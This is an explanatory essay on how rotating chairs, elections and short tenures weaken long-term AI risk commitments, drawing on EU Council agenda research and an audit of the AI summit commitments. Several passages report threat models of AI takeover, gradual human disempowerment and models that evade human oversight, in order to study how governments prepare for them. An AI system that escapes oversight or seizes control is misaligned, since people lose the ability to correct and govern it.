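# Short Terms of Office and the Continuity of Long-Term AI Risk Policy

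## How a short term of office can break a long commitment

Governments, companies and international bodies have made many promises about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from misuse in cyberattacks to a loss of human control over the technology. Keeping these promises takes years, usually longer than the people and countries responsible for them hold their posts. A different country hosts each international AI summit. The chair of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU law, passes to another member state every six months. Elections replace governments, and agencies change directors. People who design bodies to deal with AI risk, or judge whether those bodies' promises will last, need to know what happens to a promise after the people who made it leave office.

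A *commitment* is a stated promise by a government, company or international body to do something about AI risk beyond the present term of office. A government's promise to test every advanced AI model before release, for as long as such models appear, is a commitment, while an order to test one model next month is an ordinary decision. *Tenure* is the time a person, government or country actually holds a post, which may be shorter than the legal term. A *rotating chair*, or presidency, is a leadership post that passes from one country to another on a fixed schedule. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies whose agenda now includes digital technologies, has a rotating chair. According to the Banque de France, the host country sets the year's priorities and chairs the meetings of ministers and officials.

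A *handover* is the moment when one holder of a post replaces another. India hosted the AI summit in 2026 and Switzerland takes over for 2027, a handover the Swiss ambassador to India remarked on in ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss summit is on 21 and 22 June, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

Terms range from one month to fourteen years across the posts that deal with AI or that designers of AI bodies might copy. The last column shows how many times each post is due to change hands in the three years from 9 November 2026, the period in which some researchers expect the greatest danger from AI.

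| Post | Legal or customary term | How the next holder comes in | Handovers due by 9 November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the UN Security Council | 1 month | Alphabetical order of members | 36 |
| Presidency of the Council of the EU | 6 months | Order fixed in advance | 6 |
| G7 presidency | 1 year | Rotation among the seven members | 3 |
| Host of the AI summit | About 1 year | Agreement among governments | 2 or 3, if the summits stay roughly yearly |
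| US president | 4 years | Election | 1, in January 2029 |
| Chair of the US Federal Reserve | 4 years | President nominates, Senate confirms | 0 |
| Governor of the US Federal Reserve | 14 years | President nominates, Senate confirms | 1 seat of 7, in 2028 |

The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly, according to the United Nations' *Leadership Positions in the Security Council*. The Council of the EU lists the holders of its presidency up to 2030. Ireland holds it until 31 December 2026, followed by Lithuania, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Luxembourg and the Netherlands over the next three years. The G7 presidency changes hands every 1 January, according to the G7 Research Group's *France Will Host the 2026 G7 Summit in Evian* (2025), and the French Foreign Ministry lists the United States as France's successor for 2027.

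Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have fourteen-year terms, which are at the long end of the scale. One of the seven governors' terms begins every two years, and each ends on its legal date however late the governor took office, according to the Federal Reserve. A governor who arrives late therefore serves less than fourteen years of that term, though the president may reappoint someone who has only filled the rest of an unexpired term, and total service can then exceed fourteen years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* finds that many governors resign early or fill the remainder of someone else's term. It lists tenures from 70 days (Paul Miller, in 1954) to nearly 28 years (M. S. Szymczak, from 1933 to 1961), and counts 113 people who have served since 1914. The board has had seven or eight seats throughout, so average service is about seven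 years at most. An AI body that copies the fourteen-year term should expect its members to serve about half of it on average.

### Risks that outlast the people in charge

Some harms from AI would build up over many terms of office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do or on AI systems plotting against anyone. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, this unintended influence fades, which weakens people's deliberate influence too. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to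 its citizens, much as some oil states do now. Firms that gain from the change can spend money to shape policy and public opinion in its favour, so a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others.

The early stages of disempowerment might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a phase of "relative disempowerment" in which growth is strong, crime falls and public services improve while people lose their say over all of it. A minister who serves two years in that phase sees good figures and no incident to react to. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose begin with measuring how much influence people still have, but they concede that many systems have no outside reference point. The natural substitute would be a long series of comparable figures, which suffers when a new office-holder drops or redefines the measures.

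*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) more formally distinguishes the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually. In the paper's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have together worn down institutions. The EU would go through 28 presidencies between now and then. The accumulative path also includes partial recoveries, and an official whose tenure coincided with one would have good reason to think the problem was going away.

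Neither work shows that this will happen. One is an argument about incentives and the other is a thought experiment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But people who classify risks have adopted the category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate pathway and places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society absorbs AI and meeting people's economic needs. That is work for labour and welfare ministries over decades, and a body that only tests models wouldn't do it.

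A sudden risk could arrive within a single term, but preparing for it would take longer. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead AI safety work at the US AI safety institute (the government body that tests advanced models), described the gaps in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He said that security at the leading AI companies is too weak to prevent theft or leaks of a dangerous system that its makers tried to hold back, and that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice trouble and respond properly. Governments can't improvise these things in a crisis, because they need trained evaluators, secure buildings and legal powers, which democratic procedure is slow to supply. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* contrasts a Pentagon directive of January 2026, which requires the military to deploy the latest models within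 30 days of their public release, with the months or years that privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight can take.

### What a handover does to a commitment

A commitment can end at a handover because attention moves elsewhere, knowledge is lost, or the new officeholder reverses the policy on purpose.

A commitment can lose attention even when no one opposes it, because a new chair has limited time and usually wants to leave a mark. When Somalia held the Security Council presidency in January 2026, it planned one signature event, a debate on the international rule of law, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Other presidents choose other themes. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government defined the strategic direction of the 2027 AI summit itself, put Fabiola Gianotti,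 the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out, and set aside nearly 6 million francs. The summit's themes include a wish to involve developing countries. The Swiss plan does not cancel what earlier hosts promised, but those promises have no guaranteed place on the new programme and can lapse without anyone deciding to end them. The EU tries to limit this effect by grouping its chairs in threes with a common 18-month agenda, and political scientists have studied how much influence a single presidency still has.

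Knowledge of a commitment is lost when the people who understood it leave and their files and habits don't preserve it. The G7 is very vulnerable to this loss. It has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, Climate Diplomacy notes, and each presidency supplies the resources for its own year. The officials who remember why a sentence on AI was worded a certain way are employed by last year's host. A country that returns to the chair doesn't recover much of this knowledge, because the gaps are long. France waited seven years between its last two G7 presidencies, and an EU country waits 13.5 years for its next turn at the Council presidency. The same loss can occur inside one government, for instance when the US AI safety institute changes director. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament asked how to insulate AI oversight from political cycles and from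 "knowledge deficits at the political level", and gave the example of the country's new AI minister, whose post might disappear in a later cabinet.

In a deliberate reversal, the new holder knows about the commitment, understands the reasons for it and ends it anyway. Unlike lost attention and lost knowledge, this is not a fault of short tenure as such. If the same people served longer terms, fewer programmes would start from scratch and fewer experienced officials would leave, so both losses would shrink. Disagreements about policy would remain. A reversal might come later, or the sitting holder might have a change of mind halfway through a long term. And when voters elect a government because it promised to change AI policy, a reversal is the intended result of the election.

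In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a policy was forgotten or deliberately reversed. Short terms create more opportunities for reversal, and a chair who dislikes a policy can leave it off the agenda without arguing against it, which looks like forgetfulness from outside. The distinction still matters for institutional design because the two problems need different remedies. Permanent staff can remind a chair who has forgotten a policy, but they can't overrule one who is determined to drop it.

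### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a commitment has a 0.9 probability of surviving each handover, whoever the holders are. Its probability of surviving *n* handovers is then 0.9ⁿ. Over five years, six-month chairs mean ten handovers and a survival probability of 0.35, while one-year chairs mean five handovers and a probability of 0.59. The probability falls below one half after seven handovers, which takes three and a half years with six-month chairs and seven years with one-year chairs.

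By the same calculation, if the chance of surviving each handover rises from 0.9 to 0.98, a commitment under six-month chairs has a 0.82 probability of lasting five years. Doubling the term without improving the handovers would raise the probability by less.

The model ignores differences between handovers and between commitments. The step from Ireland to Lithuania, which share an agenda, should be safer than the one from Greece to Italy, where a new group of three begins. If changes of government cause most of the damage, the number of chairs is the wrong thing to count, and an annual chair would hardly outperform a six-month one. Suppose also that half of the commitments are so well entrenched that they always survive, and the other half survive each handover with probability 0.8. The average at the first handover is still 0.9, but 55% of the commitments remain after ten handovers, because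 most of the weaker ones are lost early.

A later chair can also revive a commitment that an earlier one dropped. If a dropped commitment has a one-in-five chance of revival at each handover, the probability that a commitment is in force after five years is 0.68 under six-month chairs and 0.72 under one-year chairs, so most of the advantage of longer terms disappears. Whether revival is good enough depends on the commitment, since a summit declaration can lapse for a year and lose little, whereas a yearly measurement of human influence over the economy would have a gap in its data.

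### If the danger comes within three years

All of this assumes that there is a long term to plan for. On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in control on Earth and the president of the United States would be as powerless to stop them as any private citizen. Christiano said the chance is something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, conceded at the same lectures that superintelligence is closer than he had believed. These are the judgements of informed people, and no one can check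 them against a record, but they are serious enough that a design for continuity has to work if they are right.

Three years is less than one US presidential term, but a three-year period picked at random still has a three-in-four chance of containing the end of a term. The three years to November 2029 include one, since a new president takes office in January 2029. Six EU handovers and three G7 handovers fall in the same period. At the invented survival rate of 0.9 per handover, a commitment held by six-month chairs would have a 0.53 probability of lasting until November 2029.

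Continuity then requires only that a promise get through a few known dates with someone always in charge, not that it outlive a generation of politicians. On 20 January 2029, the people who can read a test result and have the authority to act on it need to be in their jobs. Fourteen-year appointments like the Federal Reserve's add little to that. Only one Federal Reserve seat is scheduled to change hands in the whole period, and a board that stable would keep its 2026 judgement of AI whether or not that judgement was sound.

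Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development sharply, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. A slowdown would also be a commitment that is hard to keep when rivals might not keep theirs. If the present governments agreed to one in 2027, their successors would have to continue it despite the burden. The more it slowed development, the longer it would have to last and the more changes of government it would have to survive.

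## How far a rotating chair steers the agenda

A new chair can deprive a commitment of attention only by controlling how the body spends its time. The best evidence on that control comes from the Council of the EU, where the chair has changed every six months since the late 1950s and researchers can draw on decades of meeting records, work programmes and laws. Many of them used to think the post carried responsibility without power, because only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most legislation. Each presidency also inherits most of its files, has a duty of neutrality and lasts only six months.

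Tallberg (2003) disputed this by distinguishing three forms of agenda-shaping. In *agenda-setting*, a chair raises a new issue with the other governments, as Finland did with a "northern dimension" to the EU's external relations after years of preparation. In *agenda-structuring*, a chair gives more or less weight to existing issues. In *agenda exclusion*, a chair keeps an issue from being discussed at all. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, gives an example from 1992, when Britain took the chair with serious reservations about a directive on working time and stalled the negotiations.

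A chair rarely has to refuse openly. Vaznonytė (2022) explains in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise?* that a chair can stay silent on a topic or put forward a proposal that the others are bound to reject. Vaznonytė also thinks that agenda-setting in Tallberg's sense has almost disappeared from the rotating presidency since 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty gave EU summits their own president and foreign policy its own chair. The forms that remain, structuring and exclusion, are the ones that threaten an existing commitment.

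### Control of the timetable and control of the text

Political scientists also distinguish between two powers of a chair. *Scheduling power* is the power to decide which issues are discussed, when and for how long. *Proposal-making power* is the power to shape the content of a decision by drafting the compromise text. A chair who dislikes a plan for testing AI models could use scheduling power to leave it until the last afternoon, or proposal-making power to change "shall test" to "may test".

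Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, shows that the presidency's powers to schedule business and to draft compromises come from different sources. The Council's written rules give the presidency the job of drawing up calendars and agendas but no special right to amend a proposal. It drafts compromises because the other governments expect it to and tell it in private what they could accept.

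Governments also resist a chair's influence over texts more than its influence over the agenda. A chair that bends a text towards its own position takes something from another country, which can answer with a rival text. Extra meetings on fisheries create no such obvious loser. Under the Council's handbook for presidencies, a chair may set political priorities for its six months but should stay neutral in negotiations. Any member state can demand that an item go on the agenda, but without the chair's help it would struggle to keep the item moving through the Council's many levels. Waiting is easier, since a hostile presidency can delay a matter by six months at most. Häge adds in the 2019 review that everyone may gain from the arrangement, because a government works harder on the files it cares about.

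This tolerance depends on delay doing little harm. Häge also observes that rotation is a particular problem where policy needs a longer horizon, and interprets the permanent chairs for EU summits and foreign affairs as a response to that problem.

### Twenty years of meeting time

Häge used meeting time to measure how much presidencies shift the Council's attention. Before ministers see a draft law, officials from the member states go through it in specialised committees called working parties, which settle most of the detail. The Council's secretariat supplied lists of 78,959 meetings of all kinds. Häge picked out the working parties, assigned each to one of 17 policy areas and added up the half-day slots for each month from January 1995 to December 2014. The data cover 220 months and 40 presidencies, excluding August, when few meetings take place. Häge measured attention to each area as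 its share of that month's total meeting time.

Attention to a policy area can drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the chair, such as the EU gaining new powers. So Häge first fitted a smooth curve to each area's series and subtracted it. What remains is how far each month lies above or below the trend. A statistical model then splits these departures into parts:

attention in a month = average + presidency effect + month-of-year effect + leftover

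The month-of-year effect captures seasonal patterns, and the residual captures whatever was specific to a single month. Presidencies would account for nearly all the variation if an area's share jumped every January and July and stayed flat in between, and for almost none if it varied as much within each presidency as between them.

As an invented example, suppose an area takes 3% of meeting time on average, and the typical departure from that average (the standard deviation) is 0.6 of a percentage point for presidencies, 0.2 for months of the year and 0.9 for the leftover. To compare them, we square the standard deviations to get variances, which can be added. The variances are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.81, which total 1.21. Presidencies therefore account for 0.36/1.21, or 30%, of the variance, months of the year for 3% and the leftover for 67%.

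Häge also reports the presidency's typical departure as a percentage of the area's average share, which here is 0.6 out of 3, or 20%. This percentage indicates whether the fluctuation is big enough to matter, while the variance share measures how much of the fluctuation is associated with the chair. If the area took 6% of meeting time and everything else stayed the same, the presidency's share of the variance would still be 30%, but its typical departure would be only 10% of the average.

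| Policy area | Typical departure under a presidency, relative to the area's average share | Share of variance that goes with presidencies |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 31% | 37% |
| Telecommunications | 29% | 29% |
| Transport | 5% | 10% |
| Education, youth and culture | 5% | 6% |
| Foreign affairs | 3% | More than 10% |
| Environment | 0% | 0% |

Development and fisheries come close to telecommunications, at 29% and 28% of the variance, and most other areas are lower. The high figure for telecommunications matters for AI because the Council later negotiated the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, through its telecommunications working party.

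A departure of 31% is large but rarely ruinous. If presidency effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one presidency in six would give research less than 69% of its usual attention, and about one in nineteen would give it less than half. With two presidencies a year, the latter would happen about once a decade. Because the effects are departures from a trend, terms above the trend also tend to offset terms below it. That offsetting is enough for a law that needs a certain total of meeting hours before it passes, but not for work that has to happen every term, such as checking whether AI companies have kept a promise.

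### Why the chair makes no difference to environment

In environmental policy, meeting time did not vary with the presidency. Häge attributes this to how the work is organised. A single working party handles all of the EU's internal environmental business, so it is almost constantly in session, and by convention it meets every week. The chair therefore has little room to give the environment more or less time.

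This account is plausible, but Häge offers it cautiously, and it rests on one policy area out of 17. The breadth of a policy area may also matter. Where an area covers many subjects, a chair can take time from one to spend on another and leave the total unchanged. Häge suggests this for foreign affairs, where a rise in attention to human rights might cancel a fall in attention to terrorism. The total for a working party that covers subjects from waste to wildlife could hide similar shifts.

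A fixed slot doesn't guarantee progress either. Häge cites an earlier study by the political scientist Andreas Warntjen, who found that the Council took more first-reading decisions on the environment when the parties governing the presiding country cared more about it. Together, the two findings suggest that the weekly meeting protects time for discussion, while the chair still affects how much the Council decides.

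### What a hoop test can and can't show

Häge calls the analysis a "hoop test", the methodologist Stephen Van Evera's term for a test that a hypothesis must pass to survive, though passing proves little. If chairs had no scheduling power, or never used it, attention should not vary much between presidencies. It does vary, so Häge can reject the sceptics' view that chairs only react. The test doesn't show that chairs caused the variation by pursuing their own priorities, because it doesn't measure those priorities. Häge considered measuring them from the published presidency programmes, but judged the programmes too uneven in length and style for the available word-counting methods.

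A crisis that lasted from July to December would look exactly like the influence of whoever held the chair. Häge replies that many outside pressures last much less or much more than six months, and so fall into the leftover variation or the trend. This reply is weaker for pressures that last a year or two. The smoothing curve uses 40% of the data at a time, which is eight years, and even the tighter version Häge tried as a check uses four years. An eighteen-month legislative push would be too short for either curve to absorb and would show up as three busy presidencies in a row.

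The Commission may add to the effect. Vaznonytė cites research by Van Gruisen and Crombez showing that the Commission times its proposals for presidencies whose priorities are close to its own. Some of the extra meetings under a sympathetic chair would then result from the Commission's timing. Either way, a commitment's progress would still depend on who is in the chair, but taking control of the timetable away from the chair might not remove the whole effect.

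The way the Council books its rooms makes a causal reading more credible. Working parties together request more rooms and interpreters than the Council has. One official from the presiding country decides among the requests, and the presidency's priorities are an important criterion. Häge learned this from interviews with two such coordinators. Warntjen's case study of disputed laws on health and safety at work covers 12 presidencies, and chairs who gave the subject priority scheduled more working-party meetings on it.

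### A null result from the summits

In *National Interest versus the Common Good*, Alexandrova and Timmermans (2013) reached the opposite conclusion about a different body, the European Council, which consists of the EU's heads of state or government. Its summits set the EU's broad direction but did not pass laws, and until the end of 2009 the country holding the rotating presidency also chaired it. The study covers 25 presidencies held by Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom between 1976 and 2008. It also forms a chapter of Alexandrova Petrova's (2014) thesis, *Agenda Setting in the European Council*.

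Alexandrova and Timmermans used the annual speeches in which each government sets out its plans as a record of national priorities, and the written conclusions of the summits as a record of the European agenda. Researchers coded both sentence by sentence into 22 topics, which gave the percentage of each document devoted to each topic. Because governments all over Europe worry about many of the same things at the same time, Alexandrova and Timmermans tested whether the link between a country's priorities and the summit agenda grew stronger when that country held the chair.

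The priorities of all five countries predicted the summit agenda to some degree, but about as strongly when a country did not hold the chair as when it did. An extra percentage point of attention to a topic in the Dutch speech went with an extra 0.44 of a point at the summits, and in the French speech with an extra 0.20. For Spain and the United Kingdom, the estimated effect of holding the chair was slightly negative.

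Individual presidencies could still look very influential. The correlation between the presiding country's own agenda and that of the summits was 0.74 under Britain in 1998 but 0.09 under France in 2000. Someone who studied only the British case would get a strong impression of the chair's power, and much of the older literature consists of studies of single presidencies.

The estimates behind the null result are imprecise because each country held the chair only three to six times in the sample. For France, the extra link during its own presidencies was 0.11 of a point with a standard error of 0.07, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as the ordinary French link. The analysis also used only 22 topics, so it would not detect a chair moving the summit's foreign policy discussion from one region to another, although splitting foreign affairs into four parts didn't change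 the results.

The difference between the two bodies probably explains a good part of the difference in the findings. The European Council met between one and four times in each presidency and dealt with whatever crisis was at hand, so a chair had few agenda slots to give away. It was also hard for a chair to pursue a private agenda, because the other leaders were watching how it used those slots and all of them had to agree on the conclusions. Working parties are made up of officials and meet thousands of times over a few years, and prime ministers don't notice an extra meeting on telecommunications.

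However, the researchers also tested different things. Häge tested whether attention changes when the chair changes, for whatever reason, while Alexandrova and Timmermans tested whether it shifts toward the chair's national priorities. Both findings could be true of the same body if each chair shifted the agenda in response to events. Nobody has run both tests on both bodies, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the institutions and how much from the methods.

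### What chairs say they will do

Vaznonytė (2018), in *Many Policies, Little Time*, hand-coded 40 of the programmes in which Council presidencies set out their priorities before they start, from Luxembourg's in 1997 to Malta's in 2017, and compared each with the one before. On average, the division of attention among topics differed by about 29%, and the rest carried over.

The carry-over varies by topic. Macroeconomics, foreign affairs, law and crime, and the running of the EU itself kept fairly steady shares of the agenda whoever held the chair. Defence, social policy and foreign trade were more volatile. Vaznonytė measured *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a series consists of many tiny changes and a few huge ones. The steady topics scored between 2.3 and 3, while defence and social policy scored 27. Ireland's sudden emphasis on defence in 2013 was one of the huge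 changes. A designer who looked at an average year would therefore underestimate the risk to a volatile topic, which can seem secure through several presidencies and then lose its place in one.

The jumps became smaller after 2006, when the EU began grouping presidencies in threes, but the overall difference between one programme and the next did not disappear. *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU* (Vaznonytė, 2020), a later article based on the same programmes, tested several explanations for the shifts, including domestic politics and a country's stance towards the EU. The importance the government itself attached to an issue explained the programmes best.

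This is the link to national priorities that Häge could not test. Alexandrova and Timmermans looked for an effect in the same direction at the summits and did not find one. But a programme is a statement of intent, and governments have an incentive to make it sound like their own. They can easily give an issue attention on paper, whereas meeting time is scarce. The two kinds of evidence support each other mainly because they have different weaknesses. Häge's lacks data on national priorities, and Vaznonytė's lacks data on actual behaviour.

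### Who gains from the final text

Besides drawing attention to an issue, a chair could try to change what the Council decides. Three studies have tested for this influence using the same dataset, which covers 66 legislative proposals from around 1999 and 2000. For each disputed point, experts placed every government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

A country may get what it wants only because most others wanted the same. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, accounted for this by calculating the outcome expected without a presidency. One of his two models assumes that governments look for a compromise, and predicts the average of their positions, weighted by voting power and by how much each one cares. For example, if three governments have equal votes and positions of 20, 50 and 90, and the last cares twice as much as each of the others, the predicted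 outcome is (20 + 50 + 2 × 90)/4, or 62.5. If the government at 90 held the chair and the actual outcome was 70, that government did better than predicted. The other model assumes hard bargaining, in which the least eager government whose vote is still necessary gets its way.

Holding the chair helped a country if it presided when the law was signed. For a country without the Commission's backing, the chance of doing better than predicted then rose from 14.5% to 30.8% under the hard bargaining model, and from 28.2% to 43.7% under the compromise model. Having the Commission on its side helped about as much. Presiding when a proposal arrived, or when ministers first agreed on it, made no reliable difference.

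Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, likewise found that outcomes were more favourable to whoever held the chair when a proposal was adopted. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that the chair had extra bargaining power only in the final stages. Because all three studies use the same 66 proposals, they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. They also describe a Council of 15 countries, and later work that Häge summarises suggests that the chair's influence may have waned after the EU's enlargement in 2004.

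Warntjen raises a further doubt about the result, because chairs may affect the timing of decisions more than their content. A government that likes the way a negotiation is going can hurry to sign during its own term, and one that dislikes it can leave the file to the next presidency. The data would then show chairs getting the outcomes they prefer, even if none had changed the text. For a commitment, this would again be scheduling power, here the power to choose when to close a deal.

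### One month in the chair at the UN

The UN Security Council changes its president every month, but Allen and Yuen (2022) report in *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* that issues important to the president are still more likely to reach the Council's agenda. This applies to elected members, who sit for only two years, as well as to the five permanent members with veto power.

The president's freedom has clear limits. Meeting time is scarce, and Allen and Yuen find that a meeting is much less likely on an issue where the permanent members' preferences are far apart, or one that touches a permanent member's own region. Much of the calendar is also fixed before the month begins. By their count, the Council met about 281 times a year in public and another 131 times in private from 2017 to 2019, or about 34 sessions a month. Many of these sessions were on peacekeeping missions that were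 already running. Most of these missions have mandates that expire unless the Council renews them, so it has to return to them whoever presides.

AI has had no such place on the calendar. The United Kingdom called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States held another in December 2024, and South Korea held a third in September 2025, each during its own presidency. All three governments were already active in AI diplomacy, and Britain was preparing its own AI summit at the time. The pattern fits Allen and Yuen's finding that presidents bring their own concerns. It also shows that little else determined whether AI reached the agenda. Sixteen presidencies passed between the first meeting and the second, and eight between the second and the third.

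A month in the chair was enough to get ministers talking about AI. But the three meetings consisted of briefings and national statements, and none ended in a resolution obliging a later president to return to the subject. The UN's more durable work on AI took shape in the General Assembly, where all member states sit. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. It is hard to credit the Security Council's debates with that, though they may have helped make the topic respectable.

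### What carries over to AI forums

The forums where governments discuss AI risk, such as the AI summits and the G7, differ from the EU Council in ways that mostly give the chair more room to change the agenda. About 70% of a new EU presidency's programme carries over from the one before, because draft laws stay on the table whoever is presiding, the Commission keeps sending new ones, and a permanent secretariat keeps track of every file. In a forum with no legislative programme and no permanent staff, continuity depends on the host's wish to carry on earlier work. The 29% that changes between EU programmes is therefore more likely a minimum for such forums than an estimate of how much will change.

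Delay also does more harm when the chair changes yearly. EU governments tolerate a chair's favourite topics because the next chair is never more than six months away. A topic neglected by a yearly host is delayed by a year, and in a body with a seven-year rotation an unsympathetic host won't face the consequences for a long time. For an AI commitment that must be working by January 2029, a lost year is a large part of the time available.

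The findings on outcomes apply less directly, but they suggest the same for the text of a declaration. Warntjen thinks the chair's advantage comes mainly from knowing more than the others and from time pressure at the end. A summit host has both advantages if it collects everyone's objections in private and drafts a declaration for adoption at a two-day meeting. But other governments can decline to sign, a strong defence that EU members often lack. This probably limits what a host can add more than what it can leave out, because few governments would refuse to sign over a paragraph dropped from last year's declaration.

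The most useful lesson for designing an AI forum comes from the EU working party's weekly meeting on the environment. A forum can fix the dates of its expert meetings before a new host takes over, so that nobody has to call them. Monthly meetings would be enough if members keep to them. But the EU working party always has draft laws to get through, and officials who meet every month with nothing to decide will soon start sending their deputies. The forum's meetings would therefore need recurring work, such as reviewing the results of the latest tests on advanced AI models.

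Even then, the host would normally run the meeting and set the agenda. So the forum's rules should also name a few items, such as progress on earlier promises, that appear on every agenda unless the members vote to remove them. A host could still treat an item briefly or badly, but it would have to ask the other governments openly before dropping it, and a commitment could no longer disappear because someone forgot to schedule it.

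## What survived each change of host at the AI summits and the G7

The AI summits have changed hosts three times since 2023 and will do so again in 2027. These are far too few handovers for the kind of statistical analysis Häge ran on the EU Council. But the summits have produced so few documents that one person can read them all and follow each promise from host to host. The same method works for the G7, which has a longer record of documents on AI.

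### How to audit a commitment

To audit continuity, the auditor first lists the exact words of each commitment, who made it and the date they meant to keep it by. The auditor then drops any promise that nobody could break. At Bletchley, for example, governments undertook to build risk-based policies while recognising that their approaches might differ, and almost any national policy would satisfy that.

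The auditor then looks for each remaining promise in every later host's closing text and marks it. *Renewed* means the signatories repeat it as something they still intend to do. *Reported on* means someone states publicly how far it has been kept. *Reworded* means the subject remains but the aim has changed or the verb has weakened, for instance from "we will develop" to "we note". *Dropped* means the text doesn't mention it. The auditor records activity separately, because staff can continue work that ministers no longer mention.

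Finding the cause of a change is harder, since the host, the American president and the industry's mood can all change within a few months. Dates help, because a change that began before its supposed cause must have a different one. It also helps to compare hosts who faced the same pressure, and to check which countries signed, since a country that forced its wording on a host would normally sign the result.

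### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain called the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the safety of *frontier AI*, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. The closing text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), carries the names of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also made three promises specific enough to track: to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and to meet again in 2024.

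The first handover was easy. The UK government (2023) announced the next hosts on the opening day, and Britain stayed on as co-chair when South Korea held the second summit in May 2024. The Seoul texts, collected in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), mention Bletchley by name and go further than that summit did. The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul leaders' declaration had also backed a separate statement at Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them, so from the start a smaller group around the United States and its allies did the more detailed work.

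In Seoul this group turned the promised research network into a plan for a network of AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then made a new promise about *risk thresholds*, the levels at which the danger from a model would be severe unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this as a key next step for the summit series.

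The agenda had already begun to widen, however. Velasco observes in *The AI Summit Series* that Bletchley dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, while Seoul added innovation and inclusivity as core themes. Every Bletchley promise survived the first change of host, but leaders now had to divide their time between those promises and other subjects.

### The companies' deadline

The most concrete result in Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, explaining how it would assess severe risks, at what threshold it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do on reaching that threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) highlights the strictest clause, in which companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't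 keep the risks below the threshold.

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, according to a UK government press release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists twenty signatories, with names added as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

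After the deadline, a tracker run by civil society groups found that six of the sixteen original signatories had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, still counted twelve in December. The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to comply to act, but the rest did not follow in the months afterwards.

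METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the eight others. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no such policy. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The six that had published nothing include all three Chinese signatories, but also the French company Mistral, which missed a deadline timed for a summit in Paris.

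The governments at that summit did nothing about the gaps. In their closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not say how many frameworks there were or ask the missing companies for theirs. In the audit, the commitment is marked as reworded by governments and reported on only by outsiders.

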